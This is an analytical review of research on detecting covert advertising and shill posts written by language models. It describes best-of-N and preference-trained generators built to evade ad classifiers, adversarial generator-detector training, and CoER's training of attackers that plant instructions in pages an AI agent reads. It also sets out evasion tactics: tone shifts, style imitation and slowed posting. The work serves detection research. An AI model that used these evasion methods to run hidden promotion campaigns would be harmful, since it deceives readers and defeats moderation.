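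Fine-tuning transferred better to V0.0, which had never seen the synthetic data. It nearly halved V0.0's catch rate, while best-of-10 lowered it by less than three points. Best-of-10 only chooses among drafts the zero-shot rewriter would have written anyway, whereas fine-tuning changes how the rewriter writes.

Every text used for the table contained advertisements, so the table gives no false-alarm rates. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% in every column. Some of V0.1's advantage over V0.4 could come from flagging more texts in general, whether or not they contain advertisements.

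Both optimized rewriters picked drafts by V0.4's score alone, so neither checked that the chosen draft still contained the promotion. Suppose the zero-shot rewriter leaves out the promotion in 3% of its drafts, and those drafts always get the lowest scores. The chance that at least one of ten drafts lacks the promotion is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, and best-of-10 would choose such a draft whenever there was one. Omissions too rare to notice in single drafts could then account for about half of the apparent evasions.

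### What ten drafts should achieve

In best-of-10, the attacker keeps whichever of ten drafts has the lowest detector score, so the attack fails only when the detector flags all ten. At a temperature of 1.0, V0.4 flags 91.85% of single drafts. If the ten drafts were independent, it would flag all of them with probability 0.9185^10, or about 43%, but it flagged the chosen draft 49.78% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, V0.4 flags 89.02% of single drafts. Independence would then give about 31%, but it flagged the chosen draft 47.68% of the time.

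In both cases the attacker gained less than the simple calculation predicts, probably because drafts for the same query resemble one another and queries differ in difficulty. If the detector flags one draft, it will probably flag the next. A product that has little to do with the question may stand out in every draft, while one that fits naturally may get past the detector on the first attempt.

Unequal difficulty across queries could produce the result on its own. If the detector flagged every draft for 30% of queries, and flagged each draft independently with probability 0.884 for the rest, it would still flag about 92% of single drafts overall. It would flag all ten drafts for a query with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.884^10, or about 50%, which is close to the observed figure.

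The shortfall is larger at the lower temperature, which fits the idea that similar drafts are part of the cause, since less randomness makes drafts more alike. By the independence formula, ten drafts were as effective as about eight independent ones at a temperature of 1.0 and about six at 0.5. The attacker still did slightly better at 0.5 because single drafts were harder to detect at that temperature. Kim and colleagues suggest that text written at a lower temperature is more coherent, so the advertisement blends in better.

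The same point matters for predicting what a more persistent attacker could do. With 100 independent drafts, the detector would flag the chosen one about 0.02% of the time. In the imagined case where 30% of queries are hopeless, the flag rate could never fall below 30%. Only a test at several values of N can show which case is closer to the truth.

### JU-NLP's preference pairs

Dutta and colleagues, who entered as JU-NLP from Jadavpur University, had the best evasion result and trained their generator without a purpose-built ad detector. They had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write several answers to each query and work the product into each one. A second copy of Mistral-7B scored how easy the promotion was to detect. For each query, the team paired the answers with the lowest and highest scores and marked the less detectable one as better.

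They then fine-tuned the generator on these pairs with the preference method ORPO. Training ran for only 30 steps of eight pairs each, about 240 pairs in total. They updated only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computing power than updating the whole model. Their paper gives the ranking part of the loss as a margin, a minimum gap between the better and worse answers, whereas the original ORPO paper uses a penalty based on odds. They used a standard ORPO trainer, though, so the formula may not match the code.

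TeamCMU's fine-tuned rewriter was trained only on the winner of each group of five, whereas JU-NLP's generator also learned from the losers. The drawback of JU-NLP's method is that the judge's best score means no detectable promotion, and an answer that never mentions the product would also meet that standard. If even a few such answers got into the training pairs as winners, the generator would learn to leave the product out.

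Dutta and colleagues recognize the problem in their comparison with untrained models. Some of those models also appeared to hide advertisements well, but the team warns that "coincidental omission of promotional language" may have inflated the models' scores, since nobody had checked the responses. The same caution applies to the fine-tuned model, although the organizers did read a sample of its output.

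The "stealth score" they used for that comparison also has a weakness. It averages the miss rate, precision and one minus recall, but the first and last are the same quantity, so evasion counts twice. A generator whose advertisements the classifier always caught, with no false alarms, would still score one third because precision would be 1.

### Results against the hidden classifier

The organizers' classifier was a version of ModernBERT, a small text model, fine-tuned on the 2025 Webis data. On that dataset's test split, it had a precision of 95.31% and a recall of 97.86%. *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports that each submission to the generation task consisted of 367 responses to 100 queries. If every query had one response without an advertisement, the other 267 contained advertisements, and the published precision and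 recall imply how many of the 100 clean responses the classifier wrongly flagged. The last column shows how V0.4, TeamCMU's classifier, did on the same advertisements.

| Submission | Hidden classifier's recall | Clean answers it flagged, of 100 | V0.4's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, second version | 0.721 | 0 | 0.618 |
| JU-NLP, first version | 0.830 | about 1 | 0.539 |
| TeamCMU, best-of-10 | 0.858 | about 50 | 0.225 |
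| Git Gud, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.910 | about 10 | 0.678 |
| Git Gud, Qwen3 4B | 0.918 | about 4 | 0.805 |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.996 | about 68 | |

The classifier almost always caught the baseline, which copied the most relevant web passage and added one formulaic sentence about the product. JU-NLP's second version did best, with the classifier missing 27.9% of its advertisements. The teams also used different base models, prompts and judges, so this result doesn't prove that preference pairs are better than best-of-N.

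The classifier missed 14.2% of TeamCMU's advertisements, but it also flagged about half of TeamCMU's clean answers, so the two kinds of answer were harder to tell apart than the miss rate suggests. Kiesel and colleagues attribute part of this to formatting, because the classifier often mistook bold text and headlines for advertising and TeamCMU's clean answers had a lot of both. A chatbot company could make its advertisements harder to distinguish in this way because it also writes the clean answers. A shill on a forum has much less control over what honest posts look like, since other people write them.

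The V0.4 column shows how well TeamCMU's rewriter had adapted to its surrogate. V0.4 caught 66% of the other teams' advertisements on average but only 22.5% of TeamCMU's, lower than the 49.78% in the team's own test. The hidden classifier caught 85.8% of the same TeamCMU texts. The attack's miss rate was therefore 77.5% against the surrogate, more than five times the 14.2% against the hidden classifier.

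Some of that difference comes from the hidden classifier being better, rather than from its being secret. On the official detection test, which had 2,055 answers with advertisements and 4,693 without, V0.4 reached a recall of only 0.479, so it missed about half of the advertisements even though nobody had optimized against it. Its precision was 0.945, which implies false alarms on about 1.2% of the clean answers. Despite its low recall, it placed third among 16 entries, including baselines. JU-NLP's best classifier came first with a recall of 0.758 and a precision of 0.788, which implies false alarms on about 9% of the clean answers.

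Keeping a detector secret also doesn't help much if it resembles the surrogate. Git Gud's RoBERTa classifier, trained on the same 2024 Webis data as V0.4, caught 73.8% of the advertisements from its own team's Qwen3 generator but only 8.2% of those from TeamCMU, which had never used the classifier. JU-NLP's winning classifier had also learned from the 2024 data but still caught 71.2% of TeamCMU's advertisements. Shared training data may make an attack more likely to carry over, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

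The generation task did not return in 2026. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* asked teams to classify answers, mark the exact words of an advertisement and remove it without damaging the rest of the answer. Human annotators and a language model were to rate the repaired answers for fluency, relevance and correctness. The advertising papers scheduled for Touché's September sessions were about detection and removal, so the 2026 edition offers no new miss rates to compare with those from 2025. All the 2025 submissions used generators with 4 to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well the hidden classifier would detect advertisements written by a much stronger model.

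## Training generator and detector against each other

The teams at Touché optimized their generators against fixed classifiers. In co-evolution the detector also learns from every batch, so a trick that works in one round may fail in the next. Whether this produces a better detector depends largely on the order of the updates and on which old posts and opponents the builder keeps.

### The best detector for a fixed generator

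The last section used *D* for a suspicion score. The usual formula for the contest runs the other way, so here *D*(*x*) is the probability the detector gives to post *x* being honest. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability (or density) of post *x* among honest posts, and *q*(*x*) the same among the generator's shill posts. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the objective is

min over *G*, max over *D*, of: average of log *D*(*x*) over honest posts + average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over shill posts.

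The detector raises this sum by giving honest posts a high *D* and shill posts a low one. The generator, *G*, affects only the shill term, which it lowers by writing posts that the detector scores as honest.

Now hold the generator fixed. A single post *x* contributes *p* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*) to the sum. The derivative with respect to *D* is *p*/*D* − *q*/(1 − *D*), which is zero when

*D*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

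This is a maximum because the second derivative is negative. A post three times as likely among honest posts as among shill posts gets a *D* of 0.75.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation for EvoBot, a language model that learns to write tweets a bot detector will take for human. If the bot's tweets matched human tweets exactly, *p* would equal *q* everywhere and *D* would always be one half, so the detector could only guess, with an AUC of 0.5. The paper proves that this is the best outcome for the bot, assuming that bots and humans have the same mix of user profiles and that the detector is always the best possible one. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this optimum.

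The value of one half also depends on the equal mix. If honest posts outnumber shills 99 to 1, a post with equal *p* and *q* is 99% likely to be honest. A builder who trains the detector on an equal mix therefore has to choose a new threshold before using it on a real forum.

### What the payload changes

A shill generator can't match honest posts exactly, because its posts must promote something and most honest posts don't. Suppose 2% of a forum's honest posts recommend a certain brand, and every shill post must recommend it. The generator's best strategy is to write recommendations exactly like the honest ones. Among recommendations, *q* is then 50 times *p*, so the best detector gives each one a *D* of 1/51, or about 0.02. It gives every other post a *D* of 1, which results in an AUC of 0.99.

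This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the detector has only learned to flag everyone who recommends the brand. If shills make up 1% of 10,000 posts, it flags all 100 of them along with 198 honest recommendations, for a precision of about a third. It can't use the text to tell paid recommendations from honest ones, because both have the same distribution. In a thread where someone has asked for suggestions and half the honest replies recommend the brand, *D* for a recommendation rises to 1/3 and the AUC falls to 0.75.

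The promotional content of a shill post is always visible, but the post can still hide the writer's interest in promoting it. Real generators are far from hiding that interest perfectly, and adversarial training teaches the detector to use whatever differences remain between generated and genuine posts.

### One full cycle

The cycle starts with a warm-up, in which the builder trains the detector on labelled posts and fine-tunes the generator to imitate real ones. If the detector begins by guessing, the generator learns nothing useful from its scores. A similar problem arises if the detector is too far ahead, because every draft fails and none looks better than the rest. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to plant malicious instructions in the web pages and emails that an AI agent reads. The attacker receives a reward only at the end of a run, which gives it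 little to learn from, so they first fine-tuned it on 3,995 successful runs by two other models. This gave it a wider range of attacks to start with.

The builder then freezes the detector while the generator trains. Otherwise, two drafts might get different scores only because the detector changed between them. EvoBot's detector also uses account details and follower links, so Kong and colleagues hold those fixed while it compares drafts.

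The builder then updates the generator, choosing a training method and a number of drafts per prompt. Kong and colleagues draw two drafts for each of 1,024 sampled bot accounts per round and train on the pairs with DPO, because they expected reinforcement learning on the detector's probabilities to be unstable. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO with groups of eight to train an attacker that hides instructions in scientific papers, and an AI reviewer has to ignore those instructions. More drafts give a better chance of finding a clear winner, but scoring them takes more compute. *SafeReview* used four of its eight graphics processors only to run the reviewer during this stage.

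The builder also has to decide how far the generator may drift from a reference copy. A tight limit keeps it from finding new strategies, while a loose one may let it produce text that fools the detector but wouldn't fool a reader. Xin and colleagues reset the reference to the latest version of the generator each round, which keeps each step small but allows large changes over time. The builder can end the update when the detector's accuracy falls to a set level, as Gao and colleagues did in their Reddit experiment.

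After training, the generator should write a new batch of posts for the detector, because drafts left over from training come partly from earlier, weaker versions. Xin and colleagues generate new attacks at this point for that reason.

Every post then needs a check before it enters the detector's training set. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built DuoGuard, a filter for harmful text in several languages. Its generator takes a text already labelled safe or harmful and writes a new one in another language that should have the same label. A copy of the generator saved before the adversarial training rates the result from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), and the system keeps it only if the rating roughly agrees with the label. The system also discards refusals and any text more than 200 characters longer or shorter than the original.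 A system for shill posts would instead check that each post contains the payload and still hides the author's interest.

The detector now trains on new and old posts together. Deng and colleagues add only the texts that the classifier got wrong, then retrain it from scratch on everything collected so far. Their generator writes safe examples as well as harmful ones, so the classifier can't infer the label from signs of machine writing, and each round also produces hard negatives. Generating both kinds seems well worth copying in a shill contest, where the generator would also write honest posts that the detector wrongly flags.

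The last step is to test the detector on real posts that neither model has trained on, measuring false alarms as well as recall. It makes more sense to stop training when the results on real posts level off or the money runs out than when the detector's score against the current generator falls, because a lower score may only mean that the generator has improved. A DuoGuard round takes about 10 hours to train the classifier, 48 to generate text and 16 to train the generator, on H100-class processors. The builder should save both models after each round so that every detector can be tested against every generator, which is called cross-play.

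### A game that never settles

The attacker and detector may keep cycling through the same strategies even if each makes the best possible update. Suppose an attacker can write either hype, which reaches an audience of 1.0, or a neutral question that mentions the product, which reaches 0.6. The detector can flag only one style, and posts in that style reach nobody. In practice, the detector might be limited to one style because flagging both would hit too many honest users.

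| Reach | Detector watches hype | Detector watches questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes hype | 0 | 1.0 |
| Attacker writes a question | 0.6 | 0 |

If the detector watches for hype, the attacker switches to questions. The detector then watches for questions, the attacker goes back to hype, and the detector follows. The reach after each update would be 0.6, 0, 1.0, 0, repeating forever. Anyone who stopped just after a detector update would wrongly conclude that no shill post gets through, because an attacker who responded to the saved detector would reach 0.6 if it watched for hype and 1.0 if it watched for questions.

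The game has a stable solution in which both sides mix their strategies. If the attacker writes hype with probability *h*, expected reach is 0.6(1 − *h*) when the detector watches hype and *h* when it watches questions. The two are equal at *h* = 0.375, where the detector gains nothing by switching. If the detector watches hype with probability *w*, hype has an expected reach of 1 − *w* and a question 0.6*w*. These are equal at *w* = 0.625, where expected reach is 0.375 whatever the attacker does. The attacker uses hype less than half the time, even though it reaches more people when unwatched, because the detector watches for it more often.

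When the generator and detector take turns updating, they miss the stable mixture of strategies because each responds only to the other's latest strategy. If each instead responds to the average of the other's strategies so far, those averages converge on the stable mixture. An opponent pool applies this idea to language models by saving earlier versions of the generator and detector and mixing them into training.

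### Opponent pools in CoER

*CoER* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) uses pools for both the attacker and the defender. Both start from Qwen3.5-9B. The defender is an agent that has to finish a user's task without obeying planted instructions.

| Attacker | Defender | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | Latest | 40% |
| Saved | Latest | 25% |
| Latest | Saved | 25% |
| Fixed template | Latest | 10% |

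Saved versions never change, so only the latest player learns in a run against one. Each side has four slots for saved versions. The system saves a candidate every 10 updates and may change the pool every 20. A new candidate gets a trial slot until it has played at least 32 times in each of seven task areas, such as banking and travel. After that, its chance of a place in the pool depends on its average reward across all seven areas.

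When attacks are selected by reward, an old attack that the defender has learned to stop will earn little and may drop out of the pool. The defender could then lose the ability to stop it. Zhang and colleagues describe the selection rule as a heuristic. To guard against this loss, a shill contest could reserve a slot for a randomly chosen old generator, or keep some posts from every round in the detector's training data.

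The pools helped slightly. With one training run per version, the defender safely completed 51.7% of attacked tasks when trained without pools and 54.1% when both sides had them. A pool on only one side gave 52.2% or 52.7%, depending on which side had it. When the researchers repeated the evaluation three times, attacks succeeded 28.1% of the time without pools and 25.8% with them, compared with 41.3% against the untrained model.

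A later stage of fine-tuning improved the defender much more. Zhang and colleagues had the saved attackers target two stronger models and kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely. They then trained the defender on 5,760 examples, about 15% of which contained no triggered attack. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 0.2%, and safe completion rose from 54.8% to 76.2%.

Part of that gain still came from training the models against each other. In a separate comparison, the researchers varied the starting model and the source of the fine-tuning examples but kept the amount of data the same. The table shows the share of attacked tasks completed safely.

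| Starting model | Examples from fixed attacks | Examples from saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.0% | 67.0% |
| Trained in the contest | 65.0% | 75.4% |

For shill detection, this suggests having all the saved generators write a last batch of posts after adversarial training ends, checking the batch carefully, and then fine-tuning the detector on it one final time.

### Systems that update different things

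EvoBot and DuoGuard update the weights of both the generator and the detector, but not all systems do. *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) introduces SALF, which revises written instructions instead. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) describes REACT, whose attacker improves by finding better examples to imitate.

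| System | What the detector looks for | What changes on the attacker's side | What changes on the detector's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBot | Bot accounts | Generator's weights | A new classifier each round, averaged with the old ones |
| REACT | Machine-written text | A stand-in detector and a pool of examples | Detector's weights |
| SALF | Fake news | Written instructions | Written instructions |
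| DuoGuard | Harmful text | Generator's weights | Classifier's weights |

None of the four trains on promotion, and neither does *CoER* or *SafeReview*. The results below are therefore evidence about training methods, and they don't show how often to expect a detector to miss shill posts.

**EvoBot.** Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on tweets by real users in 12 Twitter communities, where roughly one account in eight was a bot. In each of four rounds, they then replaced the bots' tweets with the generator's latest output and trained a new classifier on the result. The table pairs each detector with a bot version newer than any in its training data. The last column gives the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, a rough measure of variety.

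| Round | Detector's F1 | Average tweet length (characters) | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.851 | 252 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 0.792 | 244 | 0.751 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 240 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 160 | 0.757 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 176 | 0.763 |

The bot became much harder to detect, and most of the change had happened by round 3. Kong and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign of convergence, but two similar scores are weak evidence of that. The bot was also still far from imitating people perfectly, since the human tweets averaged 94 characters.

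The detector improved too. On the dataset's original bots, the detector from before the adversarial training had an F1 of 0.424. The newest classifier alone reached 0.457, and the average of all the classifiers reached 0.561, so most of the gain came from including the older ones. On two other Twitter datasets, F1 rose from 0.148 to 0.285 and from 0.237 to 0.343, still too low to be very useful.

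Five people also judged 300 tweets. They thought 62% of EvoBot's tweets were human, compared with 48% of those from the original Llama 2 model and 73% of the real ones. The final detector caught 35% of EvoBot's tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of the human ones. EvoBot's tweets didn't have to promote anything, so a shill generator with the same training might well pass as human less often.

Duan and colleagues designed **REACT** to train a detector from only 32 to 256 labelled examples. The attacker receives the detector's verdicts but not its scores, so it trains a surrogate detector to predict those verdicts. The surrogate picks the most human-looking and most machine-looking texts from a growing pool. A small Llama model with fixed weights then rewrites a new text, using the human-looking texts as examples to follow and the machine-looking ones as examples to avoid. After each rewrite, the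 surrogate learns from the detector's verdict, then the detector trains on both the original and the rewrite.

Every rewrite is labeled machine-written, so the training data soon contain far more machine text than human text. Duan and colleagues give the rewrites less weight in the loss to keep this imbalance from distorting the detector. Another loss term trains the detector to give an original and its rewrite similar internal representations if they share a label, and different ones if they don't.

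Averaged over four datasets, REACT had an F1 of 93.7, compared with 88.8 for the next-best detector. Four kinds of rewriting attack succeeded against it 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage points less often than against the best alternative in each setting. REACT's advantage was largest when labels were scarcest, but with 32 examples from RAID, a difficult benchmark, it was 79.3% accurate, while Fast-DetectGPT reached 86.4%. Fast-DetectGPT relies on statistical signals in the text and needs little or no training.

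SALF uses prompts in place of weights and expresses the loss and gradient in words. The generator writes a fake story, and the detector looks for logical and factual flaws through a structured debate. A third model acts as judge at the end, according to *Improving through argument*, an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university in Abu Dhabi. The generator and detector then revise their prompts.

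The resulting fake news reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 53.4% in Chinese and 34.2% in English, while revised detectors improved by up to 7.7% on the harder stories. These are best cases from different comparisons, so they don't show the exact size of the attacker's lead, but the attack clearly had the larger effect. A builder could use this approach with models whose weights are not available and read the instructions to see what each side had learned. For shill posts, the debate would have to focus on something other than factual flaws.

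**DuoGuard.** Deng and colleagues use a different objective from the one at the start of this section:

min over the classifier, max over the generator, of: average of −log(probability the classifier gives the correct label) − *β* × (the generator's divergence from its reference copy).

The generator gains when the classifier is wrong about a text's label, whether the text is safe or harmful. The number *β* sets how strongly the generator is tied to the reference. The researchers prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They also prove that if *β* is large enough, the updates converge to this equilibrium, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed factor every two steps.

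The proof makes the strong assumptions that there are finitely many possible texts, that the generator produces each with at least some minimum probability *α*, and that the classifier never gives either label a probability below some *γ*. The convergence condition then requires *β* to exceed 4/(*αγ*). With two labels, *γ* can't be more than one half, and *α* can't be more than one divided by the number of possible texts, so *β* has to be more than eight times that number. Even with only ten possible texts, *β* would have to be more than 80, whereas the actual training run used 0.01.

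When *β* is 80, a text that the classifier has only a 1% chance of labelling correctly becomes at most 6% more likely than under the reference model. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only when *β* is so large that the generator hardly adapts. Training may still work with a small *β*, but only experiments can show that.

In the experiments, a classifier with half a billion parameters averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard 3, a Meta model 16 times its size. The smaller classifier beat the other models on three of the six, but the starting data included the training sets for two of those three, so some of its lead may not come from training against the generator. The gains from one round to the next are better evidence that this training helped. Scores in Spanish and German improved most after the first round, in which only 13% of the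 generated text was English, compared with 81% of the starting data.

### How failures show up in the logs

Average reward and overall accuracy can look good even when adversarial training is going wrong, so the builder needs separate figures for old posts, new posts, honest posts and the payload check.

| Failure | What the logs show | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The detector catches more current posts but fewer from earlier rounds | Opponent pools, old posts in every batch |
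| Repetitive attacks | Variety falls, and the catch rate swings from near zero to near 100% once the detector learns the pattern | A penalty for similar drafts, more varied prompts |
| Lost payload | The miss rate rises as fewer posts pass the payload check | No reward for posts that fail the check |
| Flagging everything | Recall and false alarms rise together, and every draft earns about the same low reward | More honest posts, a heavier penalty for false alarms |
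| Label drift | People who read a sample disagree with its labels more each round, and results on real posts get worse | An independent check on labels, a fixed set of hand-labelled posts |

Forgetting can appear early. Kong and colleagues note that EvoBot's round-2 detector could do worse than the round-1 detector against the round-1 bot, and suggest that it had overfitted to weak or repetitive output. A log that records only how the current detector does against the current bot would not show this.

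*CoER*'s reward discourages the defender from staying safe by doing nothing. The defender gets 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. A quarter of the training tasks contain no attack. A shill detector could similarly avoid missing shills by flagging every post, so it needs a penalty for flagging honest users and enough honest posts in each batch for that penalty to matter.

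Label drift can be hard to notice because the detector may fit the wrong labels very well. DuoGuard discourages it in the generator's training as well as in the filter. A text that fools the classifier but no longer fits its label is never used as the preferred text in a preference pair, and is sometimes used as the rejected one. The right labeling rule also depends on what the detector is for. REACT labels a machine's rewrite of a human text as machine-written, which is correct for its task. In training a shill detector, the same rule would mislabel every honest post that a chatbot had tidied.

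## How attackers evade detection and what evasion costs them

A generator evades a detector by removing or hiding a cue the detector relied on. Wei and colleagues' survey sorts attacks by what the attacker manipulates, such as the text of a claim, the comments around it or the way it spreads. Sorting them by the missing cue is more useful to someone building a detector, because it shows which detectors will fail and where to look for other evidence.

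| Cue removed | Detectors it defeats | Evidence that remains | What the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telltale words | Classifiers that look for particular words | The product's name and the claims about it | Very little |
| Enthusiastic tone | Classifiers that treat emotion as a sign of deception | The same claims in plainer words | Probably some reach |
| Direct recommendation | Classifiers trained on open advertising | The product's name, plus images, comments and links | Prominence, since some readers won't notice the product |
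| Machine-like style | Statistical detectors of machine text | Habits of style across many posts | Computing time and some of the original meaning |
| Repetition across accounts | Detectors of copied text and shared links | Similar meaning in different words | Volume, if the defender compares meanings |
| Timing | Detectors of simultaneous posting | Similar messages hours apart | Speed, and perhaps reach |

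### Words, tone and the sales pitch

The best measurements for the first three cues come from Heineking and colleagues, who trained seven classifiers on the 2025 Webis advertisements and tested them on advertisements in four new styles. The table shows the share of advertisements that four of the classifiers caught. Newer language models wrote the advertisements in the last four columns.

| Classifier | Original test set | Overt, emotional | Overt, rational | Covert, emotional | Covert, rational |
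|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.711 | 0.674 | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| MiniLM | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.805 | 0.712 | 0.627 |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.902 | 0.808 |
| ModernBERT, word by word | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

The random forest's performance dropped most because it only detects which words occur in a sentence. Its recall fell to 0.721 when the newer models wrote advertisements from the old instructions, without any change of style. An attacker can therefore avoid telltale words with almost no effort.

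Across all the classifiers, overt advertisements were significantly easier to detect than covert ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and emotional ones were easier than rational ones in 20 of 28. The word-by-word classifier was hardly affected. It had learned to mark the exact words of an advertisement, including the names of the product and the advertiser, and even covert advertisements in this test had to name the product. Its precision implies false alarms on about 0.2% of the clean answers, compared with 5% for the random forest. It would probably do worse on a forum, where honest customers often name products.

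A covert pitch may not reduce the attacker's sales. Some readers will miss a product mentioned as one option among several, but Heineking and colleagues cite marketing studies in which customers often responded better to covert advertising. The attacker may also put the rest of the pitch in an image or a comment, as in some of the RedNote posts that Zheng and colleagues collected.

The clearest evidence on changing tone to evade detection comes from research on fake news. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to make true articles sound negative and false ones sound positive. This lowered a fine-tuned classifier's F1 score from 81.3 to 59.8 out of 100. False articles escaped detection most often when rewritten in a neutral tone. Before rewriting, a Llama model without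 fine-tuning caught 22 of 45 false articles. It accepted 10 of those 22 as real after a neutral rewrite, 4 after a positive one and 2 after a negative one.

The researchers defended against this by rewriting every article in a neutral tone, both in training and before each decision. The Llama model fine-tuned on these articles reached an F1 of 87.8 on the neutral test set, compared with 83.0 for a rival trained to resist changes in writing style. The test set had only 90 articles, so the difference is uncertain. Neutral rewriting might also help a shill detector avoid flagging posts by enthusiastic customers. But it may leave nothing suspicious in a shill post, whereas a false article still contains a false claim after rewriting.

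### Machine-like style

A language model can be trained to evade a detector of machine text and still keep a recognizable style. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, trained language models with DPO to write Reddit comments that Fast-DetectGPT would rate as more human. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. The AUC of StyleDetect, which compares a comment's style with 100 samples from the original model, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. StyleDetect had the advantage of samples from the right model, but a detector that used the same samples to compare topics did much worse.

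The researchers then built a stronger attack that rewrites each text in the style of a particular person and also trains against a detector. On single Reddit comments, it evaded all nine detectors they tried. Detection recovered as they pooled more texts from each source. On blogs the attack became detectable at five texts, but on Reddit it evaded detection up to about 50, a number of posts that many shill accounts may never reach.

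This attack needs samples of someone's writing and took 5.6 seconds per text, about ten times as long as the simpler attack. It also changed the meaning somewhat. The average similarity to the original was 0.85, where 1 means identical. Such changes could damage the message a shill post is meant to promote.

Evading commercial detectors can take much less effort. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had Gemini rewrite 991 machine-written answers using samples from 55 named authors, and the median score on QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%. They did not measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. They also had no ordinary rewrites for comparison, so it is unclear whether imitating an author caused the drop.

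### Repetition and timing

Campaigns that use several accounts leave evidence that no single post contains. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much of this evidence an attacker can remove. In *TeleTwin*, they planted invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with posts written by a language model, among up to 195 real Telegram channels. A detector of identical text caught copied messages perfectly but did no better than chance once each channel had its own wording. A detector of simultaneous posting had an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and between 0.42 and 0.54 when they posted over six hours. An attacker could remove shared links just as easily.

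Rewording did not hide the meaning, though. A detector that compares what messages mean, even across English and Russian, had an AUC of 1.00 against every campaign in which each channel pushed the message four times a day. When channels posted a vague claim once a day, the AUC was still 0.94 if they paraphrased it and 0.87 if each channel restated it in its own voice.

At an AUC of 0.94, about 12 of the 195 honest channels rank as more suspicious than the average campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find only one from the campaign. To catch 80% of the campaign in which channels used their own voices, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the honest channels, especially those that repeat the same news sources. Vague claims made no difference at four posts a day, so the attacker seems to evade detection mainly by posting less, which means delivering only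 a quarter as many messages.

Small groups are also hard to find for a mathematical reason. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, score each pair of accounts by how surprising their shared timing is. They scale the scores so that independent pairs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For a small group of *k* coordinated accounts among *n*, no test is reliable if the group's average pair score is below about

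√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)).

The limit is about 1.24 with 10 coordinated accounts among 10,000 and about 0.47 with 50, so a much fainter signal is enough in the second case. Combining *M* independent kinds of evidence of equal strength divides the limit by √*M*, so four kinds would halve it. These figures are only a guide, because the derivation assumes that pairs are independent and that the population is large.

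A defender can respond to slower campaigns by comparing posts over longer periods. *Setting the clock* (2026) warns that a very short time window can miss slower coordination. But a longer window also captures more honest people who happen to react to the same news. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which real coordinated accounts, not just simulated ones, changed their posting intervals and imitated a community's language. Slowing down may reduce attackers' reach. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), coordinated accounts retweeted much faster than others, and some of them set off unusually large amounts of further sharing.

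Detectors built on language models can also be misled by the text they read. In Orenstein and Birman's *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, an attack lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 72.5%. A defence that combined several models raised accuracy under attack to 86.2%, with false alarms at 13%.

### Did the generator find the strategy itself?

Most of these strategies came from researchers. Heineking and colleagues specified the advertising styles, Tahmasebi and colleagues chose the tones, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the posting schedules. *Scam Shield* (2025) instructed a model to remove obvious signs of a scam. Such experiments measure how much a known strategy weakens a detector, but they can't show that an attacker would discover that strategy during training.

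A detector retrained to resist known evasion strategies can look safer than it is, because new strategies may still work. In *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), retraining a detector of machine text cut the success rate of the previous year's strategies to 2.5% or less. Two new strategies, which used literary styles far from the detector's training data, still succeeded 85% and 65% of the time. A supplement recommendation in either style would look odd on most forums, so a relevance check would probably reject it.

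*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) provides a better candidate for a strategy that emerged in training. The team used GRPO to reward a model for lowering a surrogate detector's confidence. The model's evasion rate rose from 1.5% to 98.5%. It evaded detection by using simpler language, although the aim was human-like text. EvoBot's tweets also became shorter during training, but that could be imitation, since human tweets were shorter still.

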